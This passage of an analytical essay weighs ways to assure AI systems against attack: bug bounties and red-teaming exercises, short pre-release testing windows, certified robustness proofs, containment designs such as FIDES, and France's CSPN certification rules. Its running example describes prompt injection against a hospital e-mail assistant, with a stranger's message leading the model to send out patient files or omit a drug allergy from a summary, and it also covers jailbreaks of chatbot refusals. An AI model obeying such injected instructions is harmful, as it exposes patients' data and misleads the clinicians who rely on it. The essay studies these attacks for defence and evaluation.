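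Berghoff and colleagues conclude that builders need to combine several protective measures at different levels, inside the AI system and around it, but they don't call for unending attacks either. They also imagine a test like a driving test, which enforces a certain standard without guaranteeing that everyone who passes will drive well. This resembles the thinking behind fixed-effort certification, so their account of learned failures doesn't commit anyone to open-ended search.

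### Who searches, and what stops them

People run such searches in four main ways, and few of the searches are literally endless.

In a bug bounty, the developer publishes a condition and pays whoever meets it. For the e-mail assistant, the condition might be a message from an outside address that makes the assistant send out a planted test file without the user's approval, in at least eight attempts out of ten, since replies vary. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, or only invited researchers can, and the developer usually judges the claims. The bounty ends when the developer closes it or the money runs out. If nobody claims the prize, the developer learns that nobody met that condition and chose to report it at that price. How many people seriously tried may remain unknown, and somebody with a working attack could have found a better use for it. In a system card of June 2026, the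 AI developer Anthropic reports on a live bug bounty for prompt injection separately from its external red-teaming. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model and its testing.)

Public competitions bring in more people for less time. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes as the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and found that the organisers of crowdsourced exercises limited the time per participant or per task. Organisers also define what counts as success. Many people can therefore take part in a competition, but none can search for as long as they like, and surviving one does not show that a system would withstand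 a few people working for months.

A standing team of experts can keep searching over a long period. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by the time of *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), and it tries to emulate real attacks on complete systems, not just on the model. Such a team sets its own goals from a description of the likely attackers and what they want. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, expert teams had fewer limits on time and computing power than crowds did, and sometimes received versions of the model without its safeguards. With so many products to test, Microsoft's team presumably stops searching when it judges that it has done enough or when the next product is waiting. If an expert team finds nothing, that can be quite informative to people inside the company, who know how good the team is and what it tried, but outsiders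 usually know neither.

The fourth kind of searcher is a program. Typically, one language model writes attacks, a second program scores the target's replies, and the attacking model trains on the scores to improve its later attempts. The search can run continuously and start again after every update. It stops when the computing budget runs out or the attacker stops improving. But finding no failures may only mean that the attacker kept trying similar attacks, or that the scoring program missed the failures. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers train scoring programs for offensive language on existing collections of examples, which cover only certain kinds of offence. The e-mail assistant is easier to score, since a program can reliably check whether a planted file has left the mailbox.

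### Objections and replies

A hospital has to choose an assistant by some date, but an open-ended search never reaches a final result. Supporters can reply that the hospital could decide on the evidence available while the search continues, and reconsider if someone later finds an attack. It could set a condition in advance, for example that nobody has reported an attack rated at 13 points or fewer on ANSSI's scale in the past six months. This would work, but it brings back a threshold and a date, the two main features of a fixed-effort certificate. The advantage of open-ended search is that somebody keeps looking for attacks after the decision. This matters because ANSSI can suspend a certificate over a new vulnerability only if someone finds it.

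The results are also hard to compare, because Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting them. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found for only three of the six exercises, and released the complete set of 38,961 attacks for one of those three. They usually disclosed what they had paid crowd workers, but not what expert teams had cost. A buyer who doesn't know how much effort went into two searches can't tell which null result is stronger evidence. The comparison rests on public reports, so companies may have kept fuller records privately.

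Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers to answer, including which version of the model is tested, which attackers and harms are in question, what level of risk is acceptable, how much time and computing power are allowed, and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. Together, the answers would resemble a security target with an evaluation report. They would document much of the effort made by expert teams and automated attackers, but less of the effort in a bounty, because the sponsor doesn't see the hours that unsuccessful participants put in.

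Another worry is that testers concentrate on whatever wins prizes. A bounty for getting a model to help with biological weapons gives the hospital no evidence about the safety of its patient files. Even without prizes, people drift towards what is easy. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, participants with limited time kept probing the same kind of harm because they could produce it quickly, and harder kinds may have gone untested. This evidence also counts against fixed-effort certification, since ANSSI's evaluators work under time limits too, although they have to reach a verdict on the whole attack surface. A bounty sponsor can pay more for attacks on neglected targets, but only after someone notices the neglect. The sponsor is also usually the developer, who can write an easy condition just as an applicant can write an easy security target, but with no agency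 to refuse it.

Critics also complain that hardly anyone agrees on what red-teaming is. Feffer and colleagues think it useful as a broad idea but write that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and has lost touch with established practice in cybersecurity. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, written by practitioners, acknowledges many open questions about how to conduct red-teaming.

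Much of the criticism that red-teaming is vague is about the term itself. A bounty that pays out when a planted file leaves a mailbox is at least as definite as a line in a security target. The criticism does apply to laws that require "red-teaming" without defining it, because a developer could satisfy them with almost anything.

Using red-teaming for official verdicts raises a harder problem. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Wood and Duggan, who insist that red-teaming "is not an audit" and warn that people may share less about vulnerabilities if they treat it as one. A developer that could lose its certificate over any vulnerability it finds has a reason not to look very hard. An outside laboratory that tests for a fixed number of days has less freedom to reduce its effort.

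### Testing before release also has deadlines

Developers of the most advanced models do a great deal of adversarial testing, but outside testing before a release is short. The main European text on the subject is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers only providers of models that could cause large-scale harm, which its drafters assumed to be about 5 to 15 companies. It could therefore apply to the supplier of the e-mail assistant's language model, but probably not to the assistant's vendor.

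Under the Code, evaluators should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, with "at least 20 business days" given as an example of what is appropriate in most cases. This is elapsed time, so the total effort depends on team size, and the Code calls for "adequate" staffing without giving a number. A single evaluator would put in 20 person-days, fewer than in a standard CSPN evaluation, and a team of five would put in 100.

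The Code calls for evaluators to have more access than most customers of a language model could expect. They should receive, as appropriate, the model's internal calculations, its written intermediate reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough computing power to repeat their tests. Providers must involve independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The tests must include "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour, where "open-ended" refers to the range of behaviour evaluators look for rather than the time they are allowed.

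Actual tests have been much shorter than 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects further figures from system cards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched in February 2026. AISI would have needed nine people working full time to fit ANSSI's standard 25 person-days into those three days. It may well have had that many, and its staff benefited from having tested earlier models in the series.

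Calendar time also matters. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing tools and public test sets, but usually lack the time to build new tests for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Extra staff help only partly, because each step of an adaptive attack depends on the result of the previous one.

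Longer tests have drawbacks too. The developer has to assign staff to support them and may have to delay the launch. If the developer keeps changing the model during the 20 days, the evaluators will have tested a version that nobody ends up using. ANSSI avoids this by forbidding updates during an evaluation, but a company in a hurry to release a model would find that rule hard to accept.

Developers supplement these short tests with other work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI also reports separately on AISI's testing of the model's cyber safeguards and on campaigns by external red teams. But pre-release testing ends at release, on a date the developer sets. The developer can also exclude outside testers. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*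 (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The report drew on the Financial Times, whose sources described concern within AISI about the decision.

The Code comes closer to open-ended search in its rules for the period after release. Providers must keep monitoring the model, and bug bounties are one suggested method. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe. The provider may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The Code sets no end date for this access,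 but it gives no comparable protection to someone who attacks an e-mail assistant that another company has built on the model.

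## The case for proofs and containment instead of attack testing

Laboratories working to a deadline and bounty hunters with no time limit both collect failed attacks as evidence. The third group holds that no number of failed attacks can justify trusting a learned component. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when a classifier merely seems robust, the most anyone can say is that a specific attack failed to fool it. BSI also warns that there is "no single bullet proof solution" to attacks on language models such as prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

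Of the group's two alternatives, proofs about the model have the stronger theoretical basis, but containment is much closer to being useful for an e-mail assistant.

### Randomised smoothing

Researchers can prove a property of a model only if they define it precisely. They usually try to prove that the model's answer stays the same when the input changes by less than a stated amount. They call this certified robustness, which is unrelated to certification by an agency.

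Randomised smoothing provides such a guarantee for image classifiers of any size. Earlier researchers had proposed it with looser guarantees. Cohen and colleagues proved the first one that nobody can improve without knowing more about the classifier. The method has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image $x$ and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
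2. Run the original classifier $f$ on every noisy copy.
3. Answer with the class that $f$ returns most often.

These steps turn $f$ into a new classifier $g$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $c$ stands for any of the possible classes and $\varepsilon$ for the noise.

An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes have to stay where they were. To find out how many votes an attacker could shift, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would lose the most from a given change. In the two-class case, its boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to the change. If even that classifier would keep its majority, so would any other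 that starts with the same share of the votes. The general result is a radius:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

In this formula, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability that $f$ returns the winning class for a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. No change shorter than $R$ can alter the answer of $g$. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

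Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx -2.33$, so $R\approx 0.25\times 4.65\approx 1.16$. An attacker limited to a change of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. None of these changes could alter the answer, because 1.0 is less than $R$.

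### The sampling budget

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the tester has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its probability. They set $p_B$ to $1-p_A$ and accepted a 0.1% risk ($\alpha=0.001$) of certifying too large a radius.

The number of copies caps the radius. If all $n$ copies get the same answer, the best available lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest radius the tester can certify is

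$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, this cap is about 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. It applies even to a classifier that no attack could fool. In the worked example, the figure of 0.99 would require at least 688 copies, all with the same answer.

This method also has a fixed budget, with the tester setting a number of samples much as ANSSI sets a number of person-days before an evaluation. If the tester uses fewer samples, the certified radius shrinks by a calculable amount while the risk of error stays at 0.1%. ANSSI has no formula for how much less assurance a pass provides if the laboratory works 15 days instead of 25.

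The guarantee is expensive in other ways. Cohen and colleagues tried the method on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, and the result holds only for that image. With 100 copies, the system took 0.15 seconds to answer without a certificate, but it declined to answer for 12% of images, and an attacker could make it decline more often. A certified answer can also be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof may only show that it will make the same mistake on every similar image.

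### How far verification tools reach

Other researchers try to prove properties of the network itself, without noise or votes. Their tools start from a permitted range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, the range in which each internal value must lie. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the resulting output range, the proof is complete. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the result is often inconclusive. When it is, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries each one.

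An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The best tools in 2026 combined calculating ranges with splitting cases.

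Proofs suit systems whose inputs are few and have a clear physical meaning. One of the competition's standard test sets contains 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can specify a region of inputs and what the network must do throughout it. Another set requires proofs that hold for every state of a simple control system. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, partly because aviation authorities expect strong evidence before they approve a learned component.

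Image classifiers are harder to verify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that could handle more than about 100,000 internal values. The 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters. The questions about it ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, though the tools can't necessarily answer them all. Some of the best figures come from seven-layer networks that their developers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one of these networks classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the leading tool could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a second network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

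Language models use a network design called the transformer, which is even harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have two and three layers because the proposers kept them small enough to be worth attempting. They classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Current language models are far larger, and nobody has verified one in this way.

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one incorrect result for the winning tool, which settled 3,164 cases, and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. They hope that tools will eventually have to output their proofs for checking. Rounding is another problem because many of the tools model networks with exact numbers, while computers run them with approximate ones. An input close to the boundary can therefore fall on either side, depending on the machine.

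### The missing range for language

All of these proofs start with a specified range of inputs. For an image, "no pixel changes by more than 2 steps" reasonably describes alterations that a person wouldn't notice. Nobody has a comparable description of the messages that might make an e-mail assistant forward a patient's file. The attacker's instruction could be a polite request, a fake policy notice or a paragraph in Finnish, and it doesn't have to be a slight alteration of an innocent message.

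Counting changed words doesn't help much either. Removing "not" from "do not send the file" reverses its meaning, while a rewrite can change every word and preserve the meaning.

One of the competition's test sets does concern language. Its creators took sentences that people might type to a chatbot, including medical questions, and produced variants by changing characters or words or rephrasing the whole sentence. They used an existing language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box that contained all the variants of a sentence. The tools had to prove that a small classifier gave the same correct answer everywhere in the box. Ladner and colleagues report the creators' suggestion that such a classifier could filter a larger system's inputs.

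A filter like this could be useful, but the proof covers only what happens after the language model has turned the sentence into numbers. A variant that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain points that correspond to quite different sentences.

TÜV Austria, a certification company, avoids the problem by making a statistical claim. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires a precise statistical definition of where the system will operate, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain. For the hospital, the test might use a random sample of the messages it receives. The result would apply to similar mail with a known margin of error, but not to an attacker's mail, because an attacker doesn't choose messages at random.

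### Treating the model as untrusted

Developers who use containment assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, so they use ordinary code to limit what it can read and do. Evaluators already know how to test such code.

ANSSI and BSI recommend much of this themselves. They published joint design principles for systems built on language models, which ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page dates to 11 August 2025. The principles apply "zero trust", an approach in which no user or component gets access merely because it is already inside the network. Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a catalogue entry from a Colombian university, lists six principles:

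- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on inputs and outputs
- sandboxing, which means running a component in an isolated environment
- monitoring, reporting and control
- threat intelligence
- awareness

The agencies leave the choice of technology to the developer. The summary of ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) highlights limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. For the e-mail assistant, limited access might mean that the model can open only the message the user has selected. ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* also covers only the architecture around the model, not the model's performance or the quality of its data.

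### One design in detail

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that enforces such limits with labels. FIDES gives every piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When it combines data, the result is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. For example, if a doctor and a nurse may read one file, and the nurse and a clerk may read another, only the nurse may read a summary of both.

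Ordinary code compares the labels with a policy before any consequential action, such as sending mail. The hospital's policy might forbid sending mail to outside addresses once untrusted text has reached the model. If a stranger's message then causes the model to request that a patient's file be sent to the stranger, the code blocks the request regardless of how the message was worded.

On its own, this policy would severely limit an assistant that reads email from strangers. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can use that name to file the message in a folder, for example, without seeing the text. If the task requires a fact from the message, a second model without access to tools reads it. This model must answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions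 to reach the main model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks and prompt injection attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. When they switched off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs they tested, including FIDES. So the checks provide the protection, and hiding text keeps the assistant useful while they are on.

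With the checks off, hiding and revealing text reduced usefulness by a modest 6.3% compared with a basic design. That figure excludes legitimate tasks that the checks would block. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

The design works better for tasks whose steps don't depend on what the assistant reads. An assistant that sends the user's manager a summary of messages can follow the same steps whatever the messages contain. An assistant that completes "the tasks due today" from a to-do list can't, because it has to read the list to know what to do. If a stranger can add to that list, the assistant has to take instructions from text it shouldn't trust.

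### Costs and guarantees in other designs

*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results for two controls on what an agent may do, which the researchers adapted to agents that work through a computer's command line. One control, Progent, reduced usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. Neither control measurably improved security, although using a model trained to resist injection did. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. A command line can do almost anything, so it is hard to write narrow rules for it. An e-mail assistant has only a handful of functions, so the FIDES results are the better guide for the hospital, even though they come from FIDES's designers.

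Designers can recover usefulness by having the system ask the user to approve doubtful actions, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can manipulate them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore argues for judging containment partly by autonomy, roughly how much an agent can do without asking a person. An assistant that asks for approval forty times a day would score badly on this measure even if it completed every task.

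Designers can also loosen the separation. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent, which does the work. The developer can adjust how much the hints may contain. In the experiments, attacks succeeded much less often and the agent stayed useful. But the design has no formal guarantee, and its creators concede that stronger attacks might defeat it, so a buyer would still have to rely on attack testing.

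Designers can give containment a formal guarantee if they state exactly what they want to prove. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers agents in which a trusted planner fixes the list of actions before the model reads any untrusted text, and a monitor watches the actions as they happen. It compares such an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. This definition avoids the problem that language inputs lack a defined range, since nobody has to describe the harmful messages. The standard is limited, however, because the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes in the plan itself. If the plan sends a file to the wrong department, the twin sends it there too.

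### Harm through permitted output

Even perfect containment leaves the assistant free to do what its developer allows. Our assistant is allowed to summarise incoming mail. A stranger's message could make the model leave a drug allergy out of a summary or report that a patient has cancelled an operation. No file would leave the mailbox and the assistant would request no forbidden action, but a doctor who acted on the summary could harm the patient. Costa and colleagues note that models also make mistakes when all the data is trusted, so this kind of harm doesn't require an attacker.

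Supporters of containment can reply that developers should also narrow the permitted output. If the assistant may only sort messages into "urgent" and "routine", an attacker can't use it to invent a cancelled operation. But the attacker could still get an urgent message marked as routine, which may be the worst outcome for a hospital. Human supervision helps if the supervisor reads the original message, but then the summary saves no time.

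*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) takes the more moderate view that a model with a strong design around it has to be robust only for narrow, well-defined tasks on structured inputs, not for any task on any text. Somebody still has to test the model on those tasks, and attacks remain an obvious way to do it. Containment would then reduce attack testing and define more precisely what to test, perhaps enough for a laboratory to do the work in 25 person-days.

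Containment helps least when a system's only output is free-form text. A chatbot that answers chemistry questions has no email access to restrict, and a dangerous answer does its harm once somebody reads it. Ordinary code can't reliably tell a dangerous explanation from a textbook one. A second model could judge the answers, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* warns that attackers can use prompt injection on the judge too.

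## Whether there is a defined function and a known set of attacks to test against

A laboratory with 25 days to attack a product needs to know at the start what would count as a failure and which attacks tend to work on products of that kind. An encrypted messaging program fails if an outsider reads a message, and evaluators can start from decades of published attacks on similar programs. But for a chatbot that must not give dangerous answers, two competent evaluators could read the same answer and disagree about whether the chatbot had failed.

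When an evaluation has a deadline, time spent deciding what to test leaves less time for testing. ANSSI settles much of that question before the evaluation starts by limiting what it will certify.

### What ANSSI agrees to evaluate

ANSSI added eligibility requirements to its CSPN procedure in January 2023, and a certificate from August 2024 still cites that version. In an annex on eligibility, ANSSI refuses products and technologies for which it has no *état de l'art*, or state of the art. As a consequence, applicants can put only these kinds of security function forward for evaluation:

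- secure communication
- identification, authentication and access control for users
- protection of stored or transmitted data, including secure erasure
- cryptographic functions and random number generators
- self-protection, such as secure start-up, self-tests and separation between parts of the product
- logging

Laboratories cannot evaluate any other security function. ANSSI singles out analysis and detection functions, such as application firewalls, file filters, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning. A laboratory considers these only as attack surface. For example, it checks whether an attacker could use an intrusion detector to get into the network, but not whether the detector detects intruders.

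The annex does not mention machine learning. A virus scanner that uses hand-written signatures is as ineligible as one that uses a neural network, so training is not the reason for the exclusion. The only reason ANSSI gives is the missing state of the art, but another plausible reason is that detection has no natural pass mark. Every detector misses some intrusions and raises some false alarms. In CSPN, one easy attack that reaches a listed asset fails a product, so perhaps no detector would pass. Evaluators would need an agreed rate of permitted misses and an agreed set of intrusions to measure it on.

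ANSSI (2024) is the certification report for version 3.0.4 of HarfangLab EDR, a product that monitors computers and servers for signs of intrusion. A small program on each machine, the agent, sends data to a central manager, which analyses it. The laboratory evaluated and penetration-tested twelve functions, including authentication between agent and manager, the checking of updates, and the confidentiality of traffic. It found no vulnerability that an attacker of the target level could exploit. The certificate does not cover the manager's data analysis, or the agents' monitoring of processes and collection of information.

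*EDR HarfangLab Endpoint Detection & Response Cible de sécurité* (Mauratille, 2024) lists two properties of the agent that the laboratory checked instead. The first is harmlessness, which means that installing the agent does not make a machine less secure. The second is self-protection, which means that an ordinary user cannot easily switch the agent off or remove it. Both matter because intruders often try to disable whatever is watching them. But a buyer cannot learn from the certificate how many intruders the product would catch.

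A hurried buyer could miss the exclusions, which come a few pages after the report's opening summary. The summary gives the product's category as intrusion detection and lists "security functions not evaluated" as "not applicable". The menu on HarfangLab's web page *Demander une demo* lists an AI engine among the product's detection engines, next to engines for signatures and suspicious behaviour. Whether or not version 3.0.4 contained that engine, the certificate would not cover how well it detects attacks.

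### Assuming that the model is already compromised

ANSSI may refuse a product if the functions outside the evaluation are so numerous or complex that nobody could examine the attack surface in the time allowed. Its two examples are products with analysis or detection engines and web portals that combine many services, such as mail, calendar and internet calls. An e-mail assistant shares some features with both.

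ANSSI also suggests that the applicant add a threat to the security target under which the unevaluated functions are compromised from the start, along with a self-protection function that ensures this does no harm to the sensitive assets or the host system. For a network probe, the developer might run the analysis engines in separate virtual machines. The CSPN rules included this form of containment before most companies had a language model.

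The maker of our e-mail assistant could try the same thing by listing the language model as unevaluated, assuming that a stranger controls it completely, and having the laboratory test the approval rule under that assumption. The hospital might then read in the certification report that no message leaves unapproved "even if the model is compromised", which is close to the assurance it wanted. ANSSI's examples do not include a language model, so it is only a reasonable guess that the agency would accept such a target.

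Containment does not rule out harm through permitted output. A compromised assistant can falsify its summaries, and a compromised probe can fail to report an intruder. The laboratory could therefore certify nearly everything about either product except the function people bought it for.

The vendor could not avoid the problem by submitting the assistant with its model switched off. ANSSI refuses configurations that do not reflect real use, such as an industrial controller with all its industrial protocols disabled, or an electronic signature product that no longer shows people what they are signing. It allows a product with too many functions to go through several evaluations in sequence, starting with some functions disabled, but does not publish the result for an unrepresentative configuration.

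The supplier of the language model could not easily apply for its own certificate either. ANSSI turns away libraries and modules that are only part of a complete product, and recommends evaluating an application that uses them. A model without an application seems to be such a part. This would hinder composition in France, since composition requires that somebody has already evaluated the model.

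### How a new technology gets in

The list of eligible functions can grow. Under a footnote to the annex, an applicant may pay a laboratory to propose an evaluation method for a new technology or security function. The certification centre then decides whether to validate the method, based partly on a trial that involves about the same activities and workload as a CSPN evaluation. The first vendor to do this for a learned component would pay for both the method and the evaluation, and its competitors might benefit, because ANSSI publishes its methods for particular product types.

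Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub, lists a specialised CSPN evaluation methodology for Ethereum nodes, the computers that maintain the Ethereum blockchain's shared record. This is a modest precedent for AI because evaluators can check a node against a written protocol, much as they check encryption against a reference implementation. ANSSI's SEPIA project has to produce a method for systems that have neither a written protocol nor a reference implementation.

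ANSSI also needs laboratories that can apply the method. It already expects them to understand any unusual technology inside a familiar product. If a network device runs on a type of programmable chip that the laboratory does not normally handle, the laboratory needs a specialist in that chip to judge whether it makes new attacks feasible. An assistant built on a language model would presumably need a language model specialist, even if the model itself were outside the evaluation.

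ANSSI's *Agrément des centres d'évaluation en vue de la certification de sécurité* (2025) describes how laboratories obtain accreditation for each type of product. A new laboratory must first find a customer willing to take part in a pilot evaluation. The customer must know about the risk, because ANSSI issues no certificate until it has accredited the laboratory. Accreditation lasts two years, and too little work in a field can lead to its suspension. An existing laboratory that wants to add a field may have to repeat part of the procedure. A market for AI evaluations therefore needs some vendors who will pay before a certificate is available, and then enough work for laboratories to keep their accreditation.

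ANSSI has been collecting some of the missing knowledge. The stated aim of its market study of detection vendors was to understand the state of the art in AI for detecting and responding to incidents. Knowing what vendors build is a start, but evaluators also need to know how these products fail and how to recognise the failures.

### Where security ends and safety begins

If ANSSI opened the list to learned functions, it would still have to decide which of their failures are security failures. *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, published by ANSSI, defines cybersecurity much as it is defined for any other computer system, as the study of vulnerabilities and of the measures that guarantee confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. Because an AI system has at least one learned component, evaluators also have to consider attacks on its training.

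ANSSI excludes unreliable or poor results from this definition. It classes wrong answers and hallucinations (statements a model invents) under *sûreté de fonctionnement*, which it translates as "safety". In its diagram, safety concerns events without an attacker, and cybersecurity concerns deliberate, malicious acts.

ANSSI makes an exception for errors that weaken security indirectly, but considers them only for their effect on security. It gives three examples. A system that sorts an organisation's documents by sensitivity may mislabel some, which then get too little protection. A programming assistant may write vulnerable code that an attacker later exploits. A system that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules may write rules that are too permissive and let an intruder through.

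This division makes a laboratory's job manageable, because nobody can decide in 25 days whether an assistant writes good summaries in general, and a security evaluator is probably the wrong person to judge that. But the definition combines two criteria, whether an attacker was involved and whether confidentiality, integrity or availability was compromised, and these can give different answers for learned components.

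A learned malware detector always faces an attacker, because somebody wrote the malware. If it misses a malicious file, it may have made an ordinary classification error, or the malware's author may have altered the file until the detector let it through. The two can look identical from outside. ANSSI puts such products in a separate line of work, which it calls cybersecurity *through* AI, and accepts that reliability may be its concern there.

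A malware detector would be one of the easier learned products to test. Analysts can agree on whether most files are malicious, so a laboratory can count misses and false alarms, as commercial antivirus testers have done publicly for many years. The test files go out of date quickly, and a good score on known malware is weak evidence that the detector will catch malware whose author has repeatedly tested it against that detector. The function is still clear enough for a laboratory to start work. The obstacle is that CSPN has no rule for how many misses are too many.

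If a stranger's message makes an e-mail assistant forward a patient's file, the case is simple because an attacker caused the breach of confidentiality and a laboratory can check whether the file left the mailbox.

The summary that omits a drug allergy because of a stranger's message is harder to classify. An attacker also caused this failure, and in ordinary language the summary has lost its integrity. But in its list of properties at risk, ANSSI mentions only confidentiality for the data a system processes and the result it produces, while it mentions integrity for the training data, the model and the connected applications. The general definition is broad enough to cover the summary, so this may be an oversight. If the model drops the allergy without any outside influence, the failure is plainly one of safety, even though the summary and the risk to the patient are the same.

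A vendor could name accurate summaries as an asset in the security target, if ANSSI agreed. The laboratory would then need a rule for deciding when a summary is wrong. The rule would have to treat leaving out an allergy as an error, but usually allow a summary to leave out the sender's holiday plans. A doctor, a lawyer and an evaluator might disagree about many omissions that are less clear than these.

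When a chatbot must refuse dangerous requests, the attacker is the user, and the person who might get hurt has no connection with the system. A jailbreak is deliberate, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and the service running, and the answer may contain no secrets. It is therefore a cybersecurity problem if the criterion is a deliberate attacker, but looks more like an unreliable result if the criterion is damage to the system or its data. None of the functions eligible for CSPN resembles refusing a request. A separate filter that checked the questions or answers would be an analysis function, which ANSSI does not evaluate.

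Evaluators can make refusal testable by replacing the dangerous content with something harmless. A developer could give the chatbot a secret code, instruct it never to reveal the code, and ask the laboratory to extract it. Everyone would agree on whether the laboratory succeeded, but the test would measure a different kind of refusal. Developers train a model extensively to refuse requests for weapons and may have done nothing comparable for the code, so a chatbot could do well at either task and badly at the other.

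*Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a catalogue of attacks by Campus Cyber and the French AI association Hub France IA, draws the boundary in a different place from ANSSI. It leaves out design errors and bias, as ANSSI would. But it illustrates prompt injection with a model that must not explain how to build a bomb, and it rates each attack's impact on reliability as well as on confidentiality, integrity and availability. An evaluator working from this catalogue would test the chatbot's refusals, while one who followed ANSSI's definition strictly might not.

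### Catalogues of attacks

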